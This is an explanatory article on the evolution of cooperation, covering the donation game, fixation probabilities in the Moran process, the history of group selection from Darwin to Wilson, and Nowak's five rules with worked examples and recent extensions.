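# Group selection and the evolution of cooperation: Nowak's five rules and when groups of cooperators can last

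## Why natural selection works against cooperation

Group selection is natural selection that occurs because some groups of organisms grow, split or survive better than others. Biologists have used it to explain cooperation, which is otherwise puzzling because an individual that helps others at a loss to itself should leave fewer offspring than a neighbour that accepts the help and gives none. In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described five mechanisms that can make cooperation spread, and gave a simple inequality for each. They are kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection. Under group selection, cooperation can spread if b/c > 1 + n/m, where b is the fitness gained by the individual helped, c is the fitness lost by the helper, n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups.

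Charles Darwin used a version of group selection in 1871, long before the formula. Most evolutionary biologists gave the idea up in the 1960s, and some have since revived it under the name multilevel selection. Biologists still disagree about how often it matters in nature, but they agree that selection removes cooperators from a population without groups, relatives, repeated meetings or any other special structure.

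### The donation game

A cooperator pays a cost c so that another individual gets a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Both quantities are in units of fitness, meaning success at reproduction, and reproduction can be genetic (having offspring) or cultural (having imitators). When two individuals meet, each one's payoff depends on both strategies:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
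|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | b − c | −c |
| Defector's payoff | b | 0 |

This is the donation game, a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the partner does, a player gets c more by defecting than by cooperating. Yet two cooperators do better than two defectors, because the cooperators get b − c each and the defectors get nothing.

Now take a population of N individuals, i of them cooperators, and suppose that it is well-mixed, so that any two individuals are equally likely to meet. A cooperator has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 are cooperators. A defector also has N − 1 possible partners, but i of them are cooperators. The average payoffs are therefore

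fC = b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

fD = bi/(N − 1)

Subtracting the first from the second gives fD − fC = c + b/(N − 1), which is always positive. This difference does not depend on the number of cooperators, so defectors have the same advantage whether cooperators are rare or common. Most of the advantage is the cost c. The small extra term b/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so has one fewer cooperator to meet. This term is negligible in a large population.

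The average payoff of the whole population is (b − c)i/N, since every cooperator adds b and subtracts c from the total. It rises with the number of cooperators, and selection pushes that number down. With N = 10, b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs run as follows:

| Cooperators (i) | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
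| 1 | −1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, a cooperator expects to receive 3 × 4/9 = 1.33 and gives up 1, while a defector expects to receive 3 × 5/9 = 1.67 and gives up nothing. Defectors lead by 1.33 in every row. A lone defector among nine cooperators gets 3, more than the 2 that each member of an all-cooperator population gets. But as its descendants multiply, they have fewer cooperators to exploit, and once everyone defects, each gets 0.

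Natural selection can lower average fitness here because an individual's fitness depends on how many cooperators are around it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. This does not contradict the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, by which average fitness increases under natural selection. The theorem assumes constant selection, in which each type has a fixed fitness.

### Chance in a finite population

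The payoffs above are averages, but in a finite population chance also affects who leaves descendants. The usual model of this is the Moran process, which Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) adapted to games in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*. At each step, one individual reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring has the same strategy and replaces an individual chosen at random. The population size therefore stays at N, and the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out that the same steps can also represent learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and imitates a "teacher", with fitter individuals more likely to be chosen.

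Because payoffs can be negative, the model needs a rule for converting them into chances of reproducing. A common rule is fitness = 1 + ω × payoff. The 1 stands for everything in life apart from the game, and ω, the intensity of selection, sets how much the game counts. In the earlier population of five cooperators and five defectors, if ω = 0.1, cooperators have fitness 1.033 and defectors 1.167, so the next parent has a 47% chance of being a cooperator. The individual that dies is equally likely to be of either type. The number of cooperators therefore has a 23.5% chance of rising in the next step and a 26.5% chance of falling, and a slight bias like this against cooperators is present at every step.

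If no new mutants appear, the process stops only when everyone has the same strategy. The fixation probability of a mutant, written ρ, is the chance that the descendants of a single mutant eventually make up the whole population. If the mutant is neutral, meaning that it has the same fitness as everyone else, ρ is exactly 1/N, because one of the N individuals will eventually be the ancestor of all and each is equally likely to be that one. Researchers therefore say that selection favours a mutant replacing the residents if ρ is above 1/N, and opposes it if ρ is below.

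A single mutant whose fitness is always r times that of the residents takes over a population of size N with probability ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). In a population of ten, a mutant with a 10% advantage takes over about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a neutral one. In a population of a thousand, it takes over about 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a neutral one. So even a beneficial mutant usually disappears. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, stress that fixation is never certain, because chance can wipe out a beneficial mutant while its copies are few.

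In a game the mutant's relative fitness changes as it spreads, and the formula has to follow it through every step:

ρ = 1/(1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁g₂)/(f₁f₂) + … + (g₁…g₍N₋₁₎)/(f₁…f₍N₋₁₎))

Here fᵢ is the fitness of the mutant type when it has i members, and gᵢ is the fitness of the residents at that point. If fᵢ and gᵢ are equal for every i, each of the N − 1 fractions is 1 and ρ is 1/N again. In the donation game with N = 10, b = 3, c = 1 and ω = 0.1, a single cooperator among nine defectors has about a 5.3% chance of taking over, roughly half the neutral chance of 10%, while a single defector among nine cooperators has about a 16% chance.

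The exact expression is hard to handle in more complicated models, so theorists often work in the limit of weak selection, in which ω is close to 0 and the game changes fitness only slightly. Fitness differences then enter the equations linearly. In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues used this limit in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* to derive a general condition for one strategy to replace another with a probability above 1/N. With the donation game's payoffs, the condition becomes −b > c(N − 1), which no population size can satisfy when b and c are positive. At ω = 0.01, for example, the lone cooperator's chance is about 9.4%, closer to the neutral 10% than before but still below it.

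Results for weak selection may not hold when selection is stronger. In the same paper, one reciprocal strategy in fairly large populations has a fixation probability above 1/N only while ω is below a threshold. A strategy can therefore meet this condition when the game has little effect on fitness and fail to meet it when the effect is large. The rule b/c > 1 + n/m also assumes weak selection.

### Spreading, resisting and coexisting

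Whether cooperation can evolve involves several questions: whether one cooperator can spread among defectors, whether a population of cooperators can resist defectors, and whether the two types can coexist. A mechanism may make one of these possible but not another. In the well-mixed donation game, the answer to all three is no. A lone cooperator has the lowest payoff in the population and a fixation probability below 1/N, while a lone defector has the highest payoff and a fixation probability above 1/N. The two types cannot coexist because each would have to do better than the other when rare, and cooperators never do.

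When the same two partners meet repeatedly, either cooperation or defection can be stable. Suppose they meet for ten rounds on average, and each either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Two tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector 14. In an infinite population, neither strategy can invade the other when rare, because the best reply to each is to play the same. Tit-for-tat spreads only once about 6% of the population already plays it.

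That barrier is weaker in a finite population. A lone tit-for-tat player still earns less than the defectors around it, but under weak selection its fixation probability, or chance of taking over, is above 1/N in any population of four or more, because the few lineages that get past the first steps by luck do very well afterwards. Whether a strategy can spread may therefore depend on whether it is judged by the first mutant's fitness or by its fixation probability. For this reason, the 2004 definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy in a finite population requires both that a single mutant have lower fitness than the residents and that its fixation probability be below 1/N.

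Population size can change which strategy selection favours, even when the payoffs stay fixed. Taylor and colleagues give a game in which strategy A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A earns more than B against either opponent, and in an infinite population it always wins. In populations of 21 or fewer, however, selection favours B. In populations of 31 to 50, selection opposes either strategy replacing the other, and A has the advantage on every test only in populations of 102 or more. Small populations can favour B because giving a partner a high payoff noticeably strengthens a competitor, and when A meets B, B earns 3 while A earns only 1.02.

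In an infinite population, two strategies can settle at a stable mix if each does better when rare. In a finite population without mutation, one of them eventually dies out, so a "lasting" mix is one that takes a very long time to disappear.

### From Darwin's tribes to multilevel selection

When Darwin tried to explain human morality in *The Descent of Man* (1871), he doubted that brave and faithful people would raise more children than selfish members of their own tribe, since a man ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". He suggested that such virtues might still have grown within a tribe because people would learn that those who give help commonly receive it in return, and because they would want praise and fear blame. His third explanation was competition between tribes. A tribe with many members who were ready to help each other, he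 wrote, "would be victorious over most other tribes; and this would be natural selection".

Darwin left open how a tribe came to have many such members. The geneticist Sewall Wright offered a mechanism in a 1945 book review, discussed in Histories of Ecology's *Wright (1945) on group selection* (2012). In a large population that breeds at random, Wright reasoned, selection removes a mutation that helps others at its bearer's expense. In a small, isolated group, random changes in gene frequencies (genetic drift) can outweigh selection and occasionally spread the mutation to every member. The mutation "cannot spread in the absence of migration", but a group in which everyone helps may send out more migrants than other groups do. Drift within groups thus creates differences between groups, and selection can act on those differences.

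In the following years, many biologists explained traits by their benefit to the group much more freely than Wright had. The best-known was the Scottish-based zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued in his 1962 book, *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*, that animals limit their own reproduction so that the group does not exhaust its food. Borrello, in the encyclopedia entry *Wynne-Edwards, Vero Copner*, describes the dispute with the ornithologist David Lack that led to the book. Lack held that selection leads each breeding pair to raise as many young as the food supply allows. Wynne-Edwards replied that colonies of such pairs would overuse their food and die out, and that colonies of restrained pairs would replace them. He knew that individual advantage could conflict with the group's, but wrote that in such a conflict "group selection is bound to win".

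His critics attacked that assumption. A bird that limits its breeding gives up offspring, while the food it saves is shared by the whole colony, including birds that breed without restraint. The unrestrained breeders therefore become more common within the colony, and individuals reproduce and die much faster than colonies do. Richard Dawkins later called this problem "subversion from within", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, which traces the argument to George C. Williams and John Maynard Smith. Maynard Smith's haystack model of 1964 was an early attempt to work out when groups could escape the problem.

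Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) had the most influence. He accepted that if animals had traits built for the good of the group, only selection between groups could explain them. He then argued that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist", at least outside families, because selection between groups is nearly always too weak. The first claim is a point of logic, but the second is a judgement about magnitudes that depends on how large groups are, how often they die out and how much migration occurs between them. Wynne-Edwards conceded in the late 1970s that theorists had no credible model in which group selection could outpace the spread of selfish genes. He soon changed his mind and defended group selection in print until 1993.

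By then others had reopened the question with more exact models. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, Wilson and Wilson (2008), both biologists and committed advocates of reviving group selection, set out the case for it. They divide the total change in a trait into within-group selection, which comes from competition among members of one group, and between-group selection, which comes from competition among groups, and they ask for both to be measured case by case. They argue that Williams was right about the logic but wrong to treat between-group selection as negligible everywhere. They also object that the early models made group selection look weaker than it need be, because they relied on sampling error as the main source of differences between groups and assumed that genes determine behaviour directly. Four decades after Williams, they found that biologists still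 disagreed. In the same journals, some wrote as if nothing had changed since the 1960s, and others as if multilevel selection had fully returned.

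## Nowak's five rules and how each is derived

By 2006 biologists had separate theories of how cooperation evolves among relatives, between repeated partners, through reputation, on networks and among competing groups. Each theory used its own mathematics, so their results were hard to compare. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, published in *Science*, Nowak (2006) treated all five mechanisms as games between two strategies. He wrote each game's payoffs in a two-by-two table and used it to work out how large the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must be for cooperators to do well. The derivations are in an online supplement.

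A mechanism alters the payoffs of the plain donation game by changing who meets whom, how often the same partners meet, or whose success counts. Selection then acts on the new payoffs, which in general are four numbers:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | α | β |
| Defector's payoff | γ | δ |

### Three measures of success

Cooperators are evolutionarily stable if α > γ, because a rare defector in a very large population of cooperators then earns less than everyone else and cannot spread.

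Cooperators are risk-dominant if α + β > γ + δ, meaning they earn more than defectors when each type makes up half the population. They are advantageous if α + 2β > γ + 2δ, meaning they earn more than defectors when they make up a third of it. If cooperators are advantageous, a single cooperator in a large population of size N has a fixation probability above 1/N under weak selection.

This last result, the one-third rule, follows from the formula for the fixation probability. The payoffs when there are i mutants appear in N − i terms of that formula, so the early stages, when mutants are few, count for more than the late ones. Under weak selection, the fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the mutants' payoff advantage, weighted by N − i and summed over all stages, is positive. In a large population this sum is proportional to (α − γ)/6 + (β − δ)/3, which is positive when α + 2β > γ + 2δ.

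Risk dominance and advantage matter most when cooperators and defectors are both evolutionarily stable. Cooperators then earn more than defectors only above a certain share of the population. They are risk-dominant if that share is below a half and advantageous if it is below a third. If cooperators earn more than defectors against both kinds of partner (α > γ and β > δ), they dominate defectors, so they earn more whatever their share and meet all three tests.

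### Kin selection: b/c > 1/r

In *How Populations Cohere*, Nowak and Sigmund (2007) retell a story that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane said in a pub that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. The only witness was his student John Maynard Smith, and Nowak and Sigmund wonder how far to trust his memory. The arithmetic is sound either way. A brother shares a given gene by descent with probability 1/2 and a cousin with probability 1/8, so two brothers or eight cousins carry on average one copy of a gene that Haldane would lose by drowning. William Hamilton worked out the theory in 1964. His rule is that selection can favour helping a relative if r > c/b, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient.

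Nowak derives the rule in two ways. In the first, a method Maynard Smith proposed for another game, each player adds r times its partner's payoff to its own. For example, a cooperator that meets a defector loses c but counts r times the defector's gain of b. The second method, Alan Grafen's, keeps each player's own payoff but changes who meets whom. A fraction r of an individual's interactions are with relatives who use the same strategy, and the rest are with random members of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's average payoff is r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bx − c), and a defector's is (1 − r)bx. Setting x to 1 and then to 0 gives the entries of Grafen's table.

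| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, Maynard Smith's method | (b − c)(1 + r) | br − c |
| Defector, Maynard Smith's method | b − rc | 0 |
| Cooperator, Grafen's method | b − c | br − c |
| Defector, Grafen's method | b(1 − r) | 0 |

The two methods give different payoffs, but in both a cooperator gets rb − c more than a defector, whether the other player cooperates or defects. Cooperators therefore dominate if b/c > 1/r, and defectors dominate if b/c < 1/r. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is 3r − 1, so selection favours cooperation when r is above 1/3. For full brothers (r = 1/2), Maynard Smith's method gives a cooperator 3 and a defector 2.5 when the other player cooperates, and 0.5 and 0 when the other player defects. For cousins (r = 1/8), a cooperator gets 0.625 less than a defector, so selection favours defection.

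In Grafen's version, r is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. This difference measures assortment, which can have causes other than shared ancestry. Nowak notes that exact calculations for sexually reproducing organisms with two copies of each gene are more complicated. Biologists still dispute how generally Hamilton's rule holds.

### Direct reciprocity: b/c > 1/w

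Relatedness cannot explain help between strangers or between members of different species. In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed that such help can evolve if the same individuals meet repeatedly, since a favour now may bring one in return. If the probability of another round between the same two players is w after each round, they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

Nowak considers only two of the infinitely many strategies for such a game. Cooperators play tit-for-tat and defectors always defect. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. When tit-for-tat meets always-defect, the tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round and defects from then on, so all later payoffs are zero.

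| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat's payoff | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Always-defect's payoff | b | 0 |

Tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b, or b/c > 1/w. The other two measures are stricter. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant if w > 2c/(b + c) and advantageous if w > 3c/(b + 2c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the results are:

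| Tit-for-tat is … | if w is above | Average number of rounds at that point |
|---|---|---|
| evolutionarily stable | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| risk-dominant | 1/2 | 2 |
| advantageous | 3/5 | 2.5 |

At w = 3/5, two tit-for-tat players earn 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 each. The two sides of the condition for advantage are then 5 − 2 and 3 + 0, which are equal, so at any larger w a single tit-for-tat player has a higher fixation probability than a neutral mutant. The rule b/c > 1/w is only the condition for stability. For w between 1/3 and 3/5, a population of tit-for-tat players can resist defectors, but a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors has a lower fixation probability than a neutral mutant.

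Always-defect is evolutionarily stable for every value of w. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c in the first round of each encounter and gets nothing back, while the defectors get 0 from each other. Longer relationships reduce the share of tit-for-tat players needed for the strategy to do better than always-defect, but never to zero. At w = 0.99, which gives 100 rounds on average, that share is about 0.5% of the population.

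Nowak calls b/c > 1/w a necessary condition. He argues that if tit-for-tat cannot withstand always-defect, no cooperative strategy can. But meeting the condition does not guarantee that cooperation evolves, partly because players make errors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Nowak and Sigmund point out that in the long run they earn no more than players who toss a coin for every move. With b = 3 and c = 1, they each average 1 per round, half of what steady cooperation would bring.

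Two other strategies can correct such mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or 2/3 with these payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If two players use this strategy and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. In an infinitely repeated game, win-stay, lose-shift is stable against always-defect if b/c > 2.

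Even then, cooperation may not last. In the evolutionary simulations that Nowak and Sigmund began in 1989, always-defect took over first, and then a small cluster of players close to tit-for-tat invaded. Generous tit-for-tat replaced them. Since hardly anyone was defecting, the ability to retaliate was no longer useful, and the population drifted towards unconditional cooperators, whom defectors then exploited. In later simulations with more strategies, win-stay, lose-shift often interrupted this cycle for long periods, because it exploits unconditional cooperators and so prevents the drift.

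### Indirect reciprocity: b/c > 1/q

People also help strangers they will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity explains this by reputation, since those who help others become known for it and receive help from third parties. Let q be the probability of knowing another individual's reputation. A cooperator helps unless it knows the other is a defector, and a defector never helps.

Two cooperators who meet get b − c each. A cooperator who meets a defector recognises it with probability q and otherwise helps it, for an average payoff of −c(1 − q). The defector gets b(1 − q), and two defectors get 0. Dividing every entry by 1 − q gives the table for direct reciprocity with q in place of w, so all the conditions carry over. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators are evolutionarily stable if q is above 1/3, risk-dominant above 1/2 and advantageous above 3/5.

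Always-defect also remains stable. If q is below 1, a lone cooperator sometimes helps defectors it does not recognise and gets nothing back. If q is exactly 1, it refuses them all and earns 0, the same as they do.

This condition, too, is necessary but not sufficient. The table assumes that a cooperator always helps another cooperator, so refusing to help a defector must not damage a cooperator's own reputation. Whether it does depends on how people judge each other. Under the simplest rule, scoring, helping always earns a good reputation and refusing always earns a bad one, even when the person refused is a known defector. Under another rule, standing, a person with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help someone with a bad one.

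Nowak and Sigmund report that Ohtsuki and Iwasa analyzed all 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting, with each reputation either good or bad. Only eight sustain cooperation and are evolutionarily stable. These "leading eight" include standing but not scoring. Nowak and Sigmund still expect scoring to play a role like tit-for-tat's, because a simple rule may help cooperation get started even if a better one has to maintain it.

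### Network reciprocity: b/c > k

The remaining two mechanisms work without memory or reputation, and cooperators can help unconditionally. In network reciprocity, each individual occupies a point on a network and interacts only with its neighbours. For each neighbour, a cooperator loses c and the neighbour gains b. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Offspring therefore stay close to their parents, so cooperators tend to have cooperators as neighbours.

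On a network where everyone has k neighbours, with k greater than 2, the average course of evolution follows the same equation as in a well-mixed population with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | b − c | H − c |
| Defector's payoff | b − H | 0 |

Here H = [(b − c)k − 2c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]. In every mixed pair, the network adds H to the cooperator's payoff and subtracts H from the defector's, while payoffs between players of the same type stay the same. Cooperators do better than defectors against both types if H > c, which simplifies to b/c > k.

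With b = 3 and c = 1, H is 1 when each individual has three neighbours. This equals the cost, so cooperators and defectors tie. With four neighbours, H falls to 0.6 and defectors dominate. Cooperators therefore need fewer than three neighbours on average, as on a ring, where everyone has two. If b rises to 5, cooperators do better than defectors even with three neighbours, because H is then 2.5. A cooperator among defectors earns 1.5, while among cooperators a defector earns 2.5 and a cooperator earns 4.

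The formula comes from pair approximation, a method that tracks how often each pair of types are neighbours and ignores longer-range patterns. The derivation assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k. In simulations, the rule also works well on networks where the number of neighbours varies. However, Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, warn that some other updating rules, which determine how individuals replace each other, lead to very different outcomes.

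### Group selection, and the five rules side by side

For group selection, Nowak uses a model in which groups grow as their members reproduce, and sometimes split in two when they reach their maximum size. Cooperation can evolve in this model if b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With b = 3 and c = 1, n must be less than twice m, so if groups can have up to 20 members, there must be more than ten groups. This simple form of the rule holds when selection is weak, splits are rare and there are many groups.

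| Mechanism | Rule | With b = 3 and c = 1 | Cooperators can dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | b/c > 1/r | relatedness above 1/3 | yes |
| Direct reciprocity | b/c > 1/w | chance of another round above 1/3 | no |
| Indirect reciprocity | b/c > 1/q | chance of knowing a reputation above 1/3 | no |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | fewer than 3 neighbours | yes |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | maximum group size below 2m | yes |

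Kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection each have one inequality that decides the outcome of all three tests of success, because cooperators who meet it earn more than defectors whether cooperators are rare or common. For direct and indirect reciprocity, the inequality only makes cooperation stable once it is common. Cooperators who are rare and scattered still earn less than defectors, but they can become common by chance in a small population, or if reciprocators cluster and meet each other often.

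The rules for direct and indirect reciprocity are necessary for cooperation to evolve, but never sufficient by themselves. The other three are sufficient for selection to favour cooperators, but only in the models they were derived from. The threshold may change if selection is strong or if individuals on a network are replaced in a different way.

### The general Prisoner's Dilemma

In the donation game, a player always gains c by defecting, but in other Prisoner's Dilemmas the gain depends on what the partner does. Taylor and Nowak extended the five rules to these games. The payoff is R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for a cooperator who meets a defector, and T for a defector who meets a cooperator. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S.

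In such a game, defecting against a cooperator gains a player T − R, and defecting against a defector gains P − S. If T − R is larger, the advantage of defecting is greatest when cooperators are common. A mechanism of moderate strength can then let each type spread when it is rare, so the two coexist. If P − S is larger, the advantage of defecting is greatest when defectors are common, and a moderate mechanism makes both strategies evolutionarily stable. In the donation game the two gains are equal, and under kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection one type always dominates.

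Kin selection shows the difference. By Taylor and Nowak's formulas, cooperators are stable if r > (T − R)/(R − S), and defectors are stable if r < (P − S)/(T − P). Two sets of payoffs give the same thresholds in opposite order:

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | r below 1/4 | r between 1/4 and 2/3 | r above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | defectors dominate | the two types coexist | cooperators dominate |
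| 5, 4, 2, 0 | defectors dominate | both types are stable | cooperators dominate |

At r = 1/2, the population in the first game settles at two-thirds cooperators. In the second, cooperators take over if they start with more than a third of the population and disappear if they start with less. The paper's formulas give these results, though a passage in its conclusion swaps the two games.

The same happens under group selection, with the fraction m/(m + n) taking the place of relatedness. Cooperators are stable if m/(m + n) > (T − R)/(T − P), and defectors are stable if m/(m + n) < (P − S)/(R − S). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperators dominate if the maximum group size is smaller than the number of groups, and defectors dominate if the maximum group size is more than twice the number of groups. Between these limits the two types coexist.

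For direct and indirect reciprocity, the general condition for cooperation to be stable is that w or q, respectively, exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Always-defect is stable whether or not this condition holds, so either defection dominates or both strategies are stable.

### What the five rules leave out

Nowak did not present his list as complete. He named three further possibilities, which the 2007 paper discusses again.

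"Green beards" are cooperators who recognise each other by an arbitrary label and help only those who carry it. Taylor and Nowak were unsure whether such cooperation was a separate mechanism or worked only when individuals interact with their neighbours, which would make it a form of network reciprocity.

When participation is voluntary, individuals can stay out of the game. If most players defect, staying out gives a higher payoff than playing, and once few players remain, cooperation can become advantageous again. Some cooperation therefore usually survives, rising and falling in cycles, even in a well-mixed population. Voluntary participation can also help punishment persist.

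Punishment means accepting a loss to harm someone who defected. Nowak doubted that it was a mechanism by itself, since the models that included it already relied on reputation, groups or networks. Taylor and Nowak were firmer, describing it as a third action added to the game. They classed punishing someone who defected against you as direct reciprocity and punishing someone who defected against others as indirect reciprocity.

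They suggested that all five mechanisms involve assortment. Repeated meetings, reputation, kin recognition, clusters and competing groups all make cooperators more likely to benefit other cooperators than to benefit defectors. But they regarded assortment as the result of a mechanism, and wanted to know what produced it in each case.

### How recent work changes the reciprocity rules

Research in 2025 and 2026 has left the basic inequalities for reciprocity in place and clarified when meeting them is enough for cooperation to evolve. In many earlier simulations of direct reciprocity, cooperation reached high levels only when b was much larger than c, even when partners met for ever and the rule required just b > c. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that this was largely because populations were small and mutation was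 rare.

In his simulations, players remember the last round or the last two, and each strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible history. Most players revise their strategy by comparing payoffs with a random role model, and a few adopt a random new strategy. When the cost c was about 95% of the benefit b, the median cooperation rate was 0.54 in populations of 100, 0.97 in populations of 1,000 and 0.99 in populations of 10,000. In the larger populations, cooperation stayed high at costs of up to 99.7% of the benefit.

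Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It produces the tit-for-tat-like strategies that can invade a population of defectors, which shortens periods of defection. In large populations it also maintains a variety of strategies, which slows the drift from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation. In populations of 100, however, more mutation shortens the cooperative periods. With 1,000 players and strong selection, cooperation was nearly permanent when between 0.5% and 5% of players mutated per generation, but higher rates overwhelmed selection.

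These results make the necessary condition b > c nearly sufficient, but they assume that games are infinitely repeated and that selection is fairly strong, unlike the derivations that use weak selection. They also assume that new strategies tend to have probabilities near 0 or 1. When Nowak drew these probabilities evenly from the whole range, the process worked much less well.

Repetition can also lower the b/c threshold on networks. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) call the threshold for a single round τ. By Nowak's rule, τ is about k on a large network where everyone has k neighbours. In an infinitely repeated game without errors, the threshold falls to (5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) when players respond only to their partner's last move, and to (529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) when they also take their own last move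 into account. With τ = 10, the thresholds are 3.4 and about 1.9. At b/c = 3, players who use both last moves can therefore sustain cooperation on a network where a single round would require a ratio of 10.

Unlike Nowak, they count cooperation as having emerged if more than half of all moves are cooperative when mutation is rare and selection weak. For players who follow a fixed response to the partner's last move, any error rate above zero removes the whole gain and returns the threshold to τ. Strategies that use both players' moves keep their advantage while errors are rare. Longer memory lowers the threshold further if the relationship is likely to continue.

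For indirect reciprocity, the main revision concerns the meaning of q. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, separate two ways in which information can be missing. In the first, others see only some of a person's actions, and an unseen action leaves the person's reputation unchanged. If others see half of all actions, each judgement is half as likely, but a reputation lasts twice as long and is worth twice as much. These effects cancel, so the condition for stable cooperation does not change. In the second, a donor sometimes cannot find out the recipient's reputation. Cooperation is then stable only if qb > c, which is Nowak's rule. So q has to be the chance that a donor can find out the recipient's reputation, not the chance that somebody witnesses a particular act.

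Punishment can relax this condition. Suppose donors help people with good or unknown reputations and punish those with bad ones, and each punishment lowers the donor's payoff by 0.5 and the target's by 4. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is then stable if q is above 1/7 instead of 1/3. Punishment is rare once the norm is in place, because almost everyone has a good reputation. When mistakes lead people to defect or give them undeserved bad reputations, punishment becomes frequent, and payoffs can fall below those in a population where everyone defects.

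Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated how much such mistakes raise the threshold when everyone shares the same opinion of each person. If reputations are always available and errors are vanishingly rare, each of the leading eight norms is stable whenever b > c. With errors, the condition for one of them, Stern Judging, is

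b/c > 1/[(1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)]

where ε is the chance that others mistake a defection for cooperation, μₑ the chance that an intended act of help fails, and μ the chance that a person receives the opposite of the deserved reputation. Under Stern Judging, refusing to help a bad person is good and helping one is bad. If all three error rates are 5%, b/c must exceed about 1.23. At 20% the threshold is 2.6, and at 25% it is about 3.6, too high for b = 3 and c = 1. Always-defect is stable at any error rate, as in the 2006 analysis, because a good reputation is worthless where nobody helps.

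All of these conditions assume that reputations are public. If people form private opinions instead, seeing fewer actions does matter, because their opinions of the same individual drift apart. A donor's justified refusal then looks like defection to an observer who thinks well of the recipient. Kim and Murase cite earlier work by Murase and Hilbe showing that, when opinions are completely independent, no single norm shared by the whole population can keep cooperation evolutionarily stable.

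## How cooperators can lose in every group and still gain overall

Under group selection, defectors do better than cooperators inside every mixed group, but groups with more cooperators can produce more offspring. The cooperators' share can therefore fall in each group while rising in the whole population.

### Two groups of ten

Suppose a population of 20 lives in two groups of ten. Group A has 8 cooperators and 2 defectors, and group B has 2 cooperators and 8 defectors. An individual has 2 offspring if nobody cooperates. Each cooperator gives up c = 1 offspring and provides a benefit of b = 9, which the other nine members of its group share equally, so each gains 1. Offspring have the same strategy as their parent.

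In group A, a cooperator gains 7 from the other cooperators and has 2 − 1 + 7 = 8 offspring, while a defector gains 8 and has 2 + 8 = 10. In group B, a cooperator has 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 offspring and a defector has 2 + 2 = 4.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among the parents | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
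| Offspring per defector | 10 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 64 of 84 (76.2%) | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 68 of 120 (56.7%) |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain 6.7 percentage points overall, because group A produces 84 of the 120 offspring. If the two groups had produced equal numbers of offspring, with the same percentages of cooperators, the overall share would have fallen to 43.7%. The overall gain therefore depends on unequal output, which is not always possible in nature. In *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2024), the case for restraint within groups disappears if local resources fix a group's output regardless of how its members behave.

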